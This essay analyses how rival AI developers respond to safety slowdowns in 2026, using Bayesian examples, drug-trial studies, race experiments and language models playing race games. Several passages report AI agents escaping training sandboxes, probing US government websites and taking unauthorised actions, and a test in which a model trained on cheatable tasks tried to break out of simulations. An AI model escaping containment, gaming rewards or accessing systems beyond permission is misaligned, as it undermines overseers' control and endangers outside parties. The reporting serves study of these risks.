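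Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives how much a slowdown should raise a rival's belief that there is a danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous. It thinks the leader would slow with probability 0.8 if there were such a danger and 0.4 if there weren't. In 100 such situations, 20 involve a danger, and the leader slows in 16 of them. The other 80 involve no danger, and the leader slows in 32. So 16 of the 48 slowdowns involve a danger, and the rival's belief rises to 0.33. If the leader would slow without a danger with probability 0.1 instead, it slows in only 8 of those 80 situations. Then 16 of 24 slowdowns involve a danger, and the belief rises to 0.67.

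| Chance that the leader slows without a danger | Belief after a slowdown | Belief if the leader carries on | Response to the slowdown at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | Carry on |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | Match |

The last column assumes that the rival matches the slowdown once its belief in the danger exceeds 0.5. This threshold depends on what the rival would gain by racing if there is no danger, *G*, and what it would lose by racing if there is, *L*. Racing is the better choice as long as the belief is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 0.5 when the two are equal. A rival that thinks the loss is three times the gain has a threshold of 0.25. It would race on its initial belief of 0.2, but even the weaker signal would make it slow down.

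Rivals also learn something when the leader doesn't slow. In both rows, the rival becomes less worried, because a leader that had found a danger probably would have slowed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A rival that trusts this can be somewhat reassured each month that Anthropic continues, even if Anthropic is mistaken about the danger.

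### What makes the signal credible

In this example, the rival slows down too only if it thinks that a leader that had found no danger would slow down less than 20% of the time. The leader can persuade it of this by accepting a loss, publishing what it found, or letting outsiders check the finding.

A cost makes a slowdown a stronger signal only if it deters leaders that have found no danger more than it deters leaders that have found one. If a higher cost halved both probabilities in the first row, to 0.4 and 0.2, the rival's belief that the leader has found a danger would still be 0.33 after a slowdown. Normally the cost should deter leaders that have found no danger more, since a leader that expects its next model to cause a disaster gives up less by waiting.

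It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's delay in November cost the company. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. By contrast, in *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story written earlier in the year, Anthropic stops altogether and loses $150–250 billion in value, partly because investors can't work out why it stopped. The real delay was much milder, and one morning's trading is a poor measure of its cost, particularly when rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating. Still, a rival would find it hard to see the delay as a great sacrifice when the shares rose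 after it was announced.

Investors may also have known about the delay already. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was part of the same delay, the November announcement contained less news than it seemed to. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay, because American companies are liable for false statements to investors. Anthropic also warned in it that safety measures might hurt revenue, but that warning deserves less weight because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves.

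Slowing down may also hurt a developer's relationship with its customers. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that talk of slowing down unsettled some startups that buy from the two developers. Moving staff is another sacrifice, especially when the move comes with conditions. When Anthropic paused some training in the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. A company that only wanted headlines would have little reason to reassign its engineers this way.

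Outside confirmation can persuade a rival more than the leader's willingness to bear a loss by slowing down. Suppose an independent evaluator examines the leader's model, and would report a danger 90% of the time if one existed and 10% of the time if not. A report of danger then raises the rival's belief from 0.33 to 0.82, well above what the more credible slowdown achieves alone. A second developer's slowdown also counts as confirmation if that developer has examined its own systems, but it adds almost no evidence if the developer slowed only because the leader did.

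### An incident in September and no incident in November

OpenAI gave a specific reason for its pause in September 2026. An agent in a training run was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company admits that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system further.

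The report is useful to a rival because it gives a date, a failed assumption and a condition for resuming, and because it embarrasses the company that published it. The pause was also OpenAI's second in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the first pause had proved insufficient, so the rival has less reason to attribute the incident to bad luck. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator, Transluce, had seen related behaviour in agents that were apparently OpenAI's, which tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that separate incident.

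Anthropic's delay in November came with no such story. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern lay behind it, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lotz (2026) presents the two together in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A rival that believes Amodei should hardly change its estimate of the danger, since by his own account Anthropic had found nothing new. The rival learns that the leader thinks its safeguards need to catch up, but Amodei had already said as much in September.

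Slowing down before anything goes wrong is more responsible than waiting for an incident, but it is less persuasive to rivals. A leader that wants its rivals to match a precautionary delay has to show them its reasoning, such as a forecast of what the next model will be able to do and a list of the safeguards that aren't ready.

With no incident to explain the delay, people came up with their own explanations. Nolan reports that rumours about encryption had spread through the industry over the weekend before the announcement. The day after the announcement, Anthropic said it had found a way to break a type of encryption thought to be safe even from quantum computers, though with no practical consequences for today's security systems. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of news coverage, lists the two announcements together. These accounts don't show that the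 discovery caused the delay, but a suspicious rival could easily connect them.

### Suspicion of commercial motives

In September, Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation published in EconoTimes, asked whether this was "a strategic retreat" and suggested how the leading companies might benefit. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies would also get time to earn back what they had spent, and a convenient excuse if their models stopped improving.

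The last suggestion fits the evidence badly, because Anthropic's newest model had just set a record on Epoch AI's index when the company announced its delay. A need for money is also a doubtful explanation for the November delay, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. It is unlikely that the company was trying to put off laws, because Amodei asks in his essay for mandatory testing and speed limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants to leave states free to go further and to keep companies liable for harm.

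The suspicion that the leaders want rules that burden others more is harder to dismiss. A large company can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one can, and Amodei supports export controls. When more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, critics called it regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and said it was naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would need an outside rule to stop.

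The publicity motive has some support too. By September, Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers. Anthropic had particular reason to care about its reputation in November. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision by pressures outsiders can't easily see.

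A leader can have any of these motives, such as wanting publicity, and still have found a danger. The motives matter to a rival because they make a slowdown more likely when there is no danger, which moves the slowdown from the second row of the table towards the first. The rival may also be too ready to believe in these motives, because a cynical explanation lets it carry on with a clear conscience.

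### A danger that belongs to the leader, or a prize within reach

Even a rival convinced that the leader has found a danger may doubt that its own systems share it. Suppose the rival's belief that the leader has found a danger has risen to 0.67, and it thinks a danger in the leader's models has a 60% chance of being present in its own. Ignoring other dangers, its belief that its own systems are dangerous is then only 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. It would match the slowdown only if it put the chance of sharing the danger at 75% or more.

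OpenAI's September incident involved both kinds of danger. The gap in the network restrictions was specific to OpenAI, and a rival could check its own network for a similar gap within a week. A model that finds and uses such a gap during ordinary training is a more general worry, because rivals train their models in much the same way. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions that summer, although Axios reported that they were running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test.

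Developers sometimes judge that their own precautions are enough. In August, a week after news broke that OpenAI was slowing work on its model Astra, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. That may have been a fair assessment of its systems, but about two weeks later, after its own incidents, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training.

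The Astra case also shows that a warning about a capability can advertise it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company slowed down partly because of early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own risk policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Rivals learned that models of this generation might be dangerous, but also that such a capability was within reach. Knowing it was within reach is valuable to a company deciding how to use its computing power, and perhaps more so to a government.

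In the example, this raises the threshold as well as the belief. If the gain from racing had seemed equal to the possible loss, and the slowdown reveals that it is three times the loss, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.75. A rival whose belief has risen to 0.67 then carries on, even though it now thinks a serious danger is more likely than not. A leader can reduce this effect by describing the failure of its safeguards in detail and the new capability only in outline. It can't remove the effect, because rivals learn something about the capability even from a brief statement that the leader stopped because the model was too good at something.

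### How drug companies react to a competitor's failure

Drug companies face a similar choice when a competitor gives up on a drug. The failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, but it may also mean that the whole approach doesn't work. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured which effect matters more.

The study followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease in phase II trials, which are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared projects whose competitors had abandoned a drug within the previous two quarters with projects of the same age and market whose competitors had not.

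| The competitor's abandoned drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies therefore treated the failure of a close competitor much more as a warning than as an opportunity. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug with the same mechanism, and Bristol-Myers stopped three trials. The failure of a drug with a different mechanism made companies more likely to carry on, but only where there were few competitors to begin with.

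Similar drugs might fail at about the same time. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their own trials, and found effects of about the same size. Exit rates also didn't rise before the competitor's announcement.

On average, companies ended 1.2% of their projects each quarter. A 109% increase roughly doubles that rate, so even after the most relevant bad news, companies kept about 97% of projects running that quarter.

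Krieger models a company's belief in its own project as a weighted average of public and private evidence:

belief = *u* × public signal + (1 − *u*) × private signal,

where *u* is how uncertain the company still is about its own project. As its own trials proceed, *u* falls and competitors' news matters less. Accordingly, projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, didn't react to failures in phase II. Being ahead within phase II made no such difference. Companies that had entered it before the failed competitor reacted at least as strongly as those that had entered after.

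Some of this probably applies to AI. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and use similar methods, so they fit the first row of the table better than the others. A follower that hasn't yet trained a comparable model has little evidence of its own, and should give more weight to a leader's warning than a follower that has already tested one.

But a drug company has a stronger selfish reason to heed a warning, because continuing with a useless drug wastes mostly its own money, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people. Disclosure rules also mean that drug companies know which drugs their competitors are testing and usually learn when a project ends, while an AI developer can keep secret both its training runs and its reasons for stopping them. Finally, a failed drug trial lowers what everyone using the same approach stands to gain, but a pause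 like the one over Astra can raise it. All three differences suggest that AI developers will react less than drug companies did, and the drug companies' reaction was modest in absolute terms.

### When one mistaken rival is enough

The discussion so far has assumed a single rival. With more rivals, the chance that all of them heed a real warning falls quickly. If each of five rivals independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly dismissing the danger, the chance that all five heed the warning is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one proceeds. To bring that below 10%, each rival's probability of wrongly dismissing the danger would have to be no more than about 2%.

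This is a case of the unilateralist's curse, described in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each member of a group can take some step alone and acts on its own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group. This happens even if everyone wants only the common good. The problem is presumably worse among commercial rivals, who have a further reason to dismiss the danger. The EA Forum's summary gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might decide alone to alter the climate.

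The curse applies to racing and not to slowing, because a single developer can create a danger but can't halt the industry. How much it matters depends on whether one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, or each adds a share of the risk, as in Gan's. It also depends on how independent the developers' judgments are. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they will often be right or wrong together. If their errors always coincided, the chance that anyone proceeded would be only 20%, but all five would then proceed at once.

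Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone when others in the same position hold back. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the unilateralist's curse to a problem in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this in advance, and a sensible developer could do the same.

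To see how much allowance is due, suppose each of five rivals has an 80% chance of judging correctly, whether or not there is a danger, and that the initial probability of danger is again 20%. One rival concludes that there is no danger, then learns that the other four have each independently concluded that there is. If it trusts their judgment as much as its own, it should now put the probability of danger at about 94%. A rival that is the only one still racing therefore has strong evidence that it is wrong, unless the others stopped for commercial reasons or copied one another.

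Conformity can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general approval often do a lot of good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. If there is no danger and each of the five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly seeing one, a rule that lets any single developer stop all the others would halt safe work 67% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 6% of the time, whether or not there is a danger, but it works only if the outvoted developers accept the result.

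## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

In race models, developers work out their best response to a rival. Real people may not, so researchers have had volunteers, policy experts and, more recently, language models play the competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the experiment closest to an AI slowdown. Pairs of strangers played online, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2,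 and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves added to a player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if that player won the race. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had played unsafe half the time faced half of that. After every round, players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

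The formulas in the paper give these average payoffs for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If players can choose only between these two strategies, the 60% and 90% races are assurance games, in which a player does better by playing safe against a safe rival. In the 10% race, a player does better by playing unsafe, whether the rival is safe or unsafe.

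### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They preregistered the predictions that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, even though two players who always did so could expect 27 points each when the maximum risk was 60% and only seven when it was 90%.

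Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because it is statistically significant if each player is counted separately but not in a regression that allows for partners influencing each other. The groups also took part on different dates and differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

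The researchers then looked for other patterns in exploratory analyses. They chose these analyses after seeing the data, so some of the results could be due to chance.

The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were about level, the odds of playing unsafe next were 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who played unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would do so 65% of the time after an unsafe one. But the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, or odds 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the larger figure therefore probably reflects pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks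 all along.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adding the coefficients gives the effect of each extra step of lead after each combination of moves.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in a player's odds of playing unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Own safe, rival's unsafe | −8% |
| Own unsafe, rival's safe | +19% |
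| Both unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play only when both players had just played safe. That effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out players' first moves. Players who opened with an unsafe move had about 1.2 times the odds of playing unsafe later.

### A follower watching a leader play safe

When the leader plays safe, its example gives the follower a reason to play safe too, but the follower also has a reason to play unsafe in order to catch up. By these estimates, a follower two steps behind a safe leader is about as likely to play unsafe as a player who is level with an unsafe rival. A two-step lead means the leader has played unsafe in four more rounds than the follower. A leader with a small lead could therefore expect its caution to make the follower a little more cautious, and one with a large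 lead could expect less effect. This roughly fits the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, in which a follower holds back only once it has caught up.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of a leader's slowdown on its rivals. Nobody assigned leaders to slow down, so those who turned cautious may have been reacting to cautious rivals.

The private risk is an even bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI. In this game, a leader that plays safe does nothing for its rival's safety, and it can't reveal a hidden danger because both players know the risk exactly. A player who expects to lose also has no reason to play safe, since unsafe moves pay more and only winners suffer setbacks. This may explain some of the risk-taking by players who had fallen behind. If unsafe moves could cause a shared catastrophe, a follower who made them could be ruined too.

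The races were also short, averaging about nine rounds, and the players could not negotiate or build a reputation. Developers can do both, which should make restraint easier, but they also have far more at stake than the players' £2. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns next.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary models don't require players to calculate a best response. Players copy whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread.

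In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. If all developers are unsafe, they win prizes *s* times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. If the final prize is close and large enough to outweigh everything earned along the way, developers are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

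The risk must be higher than that for safety to spread. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer wins half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe developer and half against another unsafe one, so its total is three times as large. After allowing for speed (*s*) and risk (*p*), safety spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

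When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers end up acting unsafely, although they would all do better if everyone acted safely. Han and colleagues report that this holds even when one developer's setback also hits the others, so the pattern doesn't depend on the risk being private, at least in their model.

One simulated race includes a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Including this strategy doesn't change the thresholds when the prize is close. When the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more than the prize, the safe and conditional strategies take over, even at a risk of 60%. A rival's response to a slowdown may therefore depend on how soon it expects the race to end.

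Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. It beats a rival that always plays safe, so a leader whose restraint doesn't depend on what its rival does is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the strategy plays unsafe once, finishes half a step ahead and has only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

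At a maximum risk of 90%, the conditional strategy that starts safe is the only one that is an equilibrium when both players use it. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, and the winner bears all the risk.

The four-strategy model matches the human data only loosely. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They report that it predicts unsafe play rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels when players strongly favour whatever earns more. People's actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation almost random to get close to these rates. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees another earn 50 points more copies that player 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The fit is therefore poor evidence that people used these strategies.

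### Effort in patent races

Older experiments measure how hard people compete but give them no choice about safety. The economist D. J. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's patent-race model and found that the gap between competitors mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. Contrary to the model, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and competition didn't fade as the gap widened.

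*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a newer experiment whose results come closer to the prediction that effort rises as the gap closes. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge from their competitor, so leaks of a leader's methods may lead a rival to invest more in research as well as save it work.

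Followers eased off in these races but not in the safety experiment, possibly because they had to pay for extra effort in the races but earned more by taking risks in the safety experiment. An AI developer that is behind could be in either position, since buying more chips is expensive but cutting safety tests saves money.

### Officials and experts at the table

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a less formal game, a session of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris played out an AI race between states and companies. The American team tried to slow its rival instead of itself by blocking all chip exports to China. According to the moderator, this raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan. A single session can't show how often players do this, but it illustrates a response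 that the two-button experiment leaves out.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then said it had already achieved this and asked for government support. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they looked for ways to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data.

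They disagreed about how aggressively to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first to reach artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

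In the online experiment, participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but they all knew the odds. The RAND participants had to judge for themselves how dangerous the technology was and how much winning was worth, and their recommendations followed those judgments.

Girven's introduction to the series describes the sessions as part of a growing body of empirical evidence on how people handle such decisions. The sessions are better evidence about reasoning than about behaviour, because participants were recommending a course for the American president and had nothing of their own to lose. They were also reacting to a rival that was speeding up, and might have given quite different advice if it had been slowing down.

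### Language models as the competitors

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game from the online experiment, each against a copy of itself. The table compares six of them with people. The last column lists the factor that best predicted unsafe moves after the first round.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
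| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk level |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk level |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the model hardly reacted to its rival. People also varied much more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found that people's races covered all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

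Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best strategy under the game's payoffs, but human players did not show this pattern. The model's moves also matched those of its rival, another copy of itself, but only because both were responding to the same risk level. These matches therefore can't show how a model would treat a different kind of developer that had decided to slow down.

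It's also uncertain how well models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, some of which are much stronger.

A model that is careful in this race may not be cooperative elsewhere. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. GPT-5 Nano, the safest player in the race, cooperated least (1.5%), and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most (71.5%). Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A finding about how one company's models treat a cautious rival may therefore not hold for that company's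 next model.

Results on the number of competitors also conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that having several powers instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points in a conflict game played by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the AI race, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs in that game, so these differences don't isolate the effect of competition.

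Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues had five of the seven models, and two others, play an executive, and varied how much that executive was said to like risk. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more unsafe play than the most cautious one. In people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. If developers ever let AI agents decide how to respond to a rival's slowdown, the response would probably depend heavily on the wording of the agents' instructions.

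## The slowdowns of 2026 and what rival labs did

Players in the online race experiment saw every move their rival made. But when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, rivals often learned of it weeks later, after most of the slowdown had ended, so it's hard to find a case where a rival knew about a slowdown in time to respond. OpenAI paused twice, each time after its models got past barriers meant to keep them away from outside systems.

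### Products held back, 2019 to 2026

Before 2026, developers who worried about safety mostly held back finished products. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. The copy was a direct response to OpenAI's decision, while Nvidia's model more likely came from a general push towards larger models.

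Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. OpenAI won the early market, but Anthropic hadn't announced that it was waiting, so ChatGPT's launch is poor evidence of how a rival reacts to restraint.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's assessment of the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is dated 7 April. In June, the company released a newer model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Most customers therefore waited two months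 for a model of this class, but Anthropic's researchers could still use Mythos Preview.

By August, Anthropic had a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it intended to use only internally, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A developer that keeps its best model for its own research may even extend its lead, because the model can help build its successor while rivals cannot test or copy it.

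Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to select partners first. OpenAI may have copied the approach from Anthropic, or the same hacking risk may have led both companies to it.

According to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic also suspended access to both new models on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. This interruption was not a safety decision by the company.

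### What slowed, and when rivals could know

The slowdowns in this table affected research and training. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Slowdown | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks and moved staff to security | From April, with the freeze lasting about a month | 31 August |
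| OpenAI restricted research runs that used tools, then work on its model Astra | From July | First week of August |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Between the July incident and 18 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Mostly in August | 31 August |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 25–26 September |
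| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Until January at the earliest | November |

Rivals had no chance to respond to the first slowdown of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks.

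That month it also put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. The move of about 150 product engineers was part of this effort and came before the summer's incidents. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer, so the reorganisation was largely over when competitors learned of it.

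News of OpenAI's slowdown came out gradually. After the July incident, the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed each one once it was secured. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of Astra.

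OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. The two-week pause had ended and had covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the more secure systems first, which suggests the restrictions had interrupted some safety research too.

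OpenAI was still preparing Astra for release. On 1 September, two weeks after this account, it published the post "Path to Astra" on its *Security* news page.

Some of the slowdown will continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, although the figure varies widely between jobs. With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% overhead would cut the work done by about a sixth. A rival that skipped such monitoring would have that advantage for as long as OpenAI kept monitoring, whereas a pause would benefit the rival only once.

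Condon reported the September pause on 26 September, while it was still in force, but rivals didn't learn promptly that it had ended. According to IANS, OpenAI at first stopped only the run involved in the incident on 20 September, so the wider pause may have lasted less than 11 days.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, the day it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

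Anthropic's delay in November gave rivals more notice. The company announced it on 30 November, along with the staff moves and the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. Its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay. Competitors could plan around the minimum length of this delay, which they couldn't do with either of OpenAI's pauses.

### Whether Anthropic matched OpenAI in August

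Anthropic disclosed its summer pause less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own, so it looked as if Anthropic was matching OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause, and reported that some people in the industry credited both pauses to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that employees had signed in July.

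The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic was matching OpenAI's pause. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of it by 31 August. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by about 10 August, before OpenAI revealed that it had paused any training for deployment. Anthropic could have heard the earlier news about Astra, but it attributes its pause to its own incidents.

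Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure of the July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own cases of unauthorised access. The disclosure also convinced Anthropic to strengthen the isolated environments where it tests models, in case a model used an unknown flaw to escape.

Anthropic then tested whether its training could produce similar behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulations based partly on OpenAI's incident. The model tried to break out and attack simulated systems. Anthropic also ran several of its public models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved as badly.

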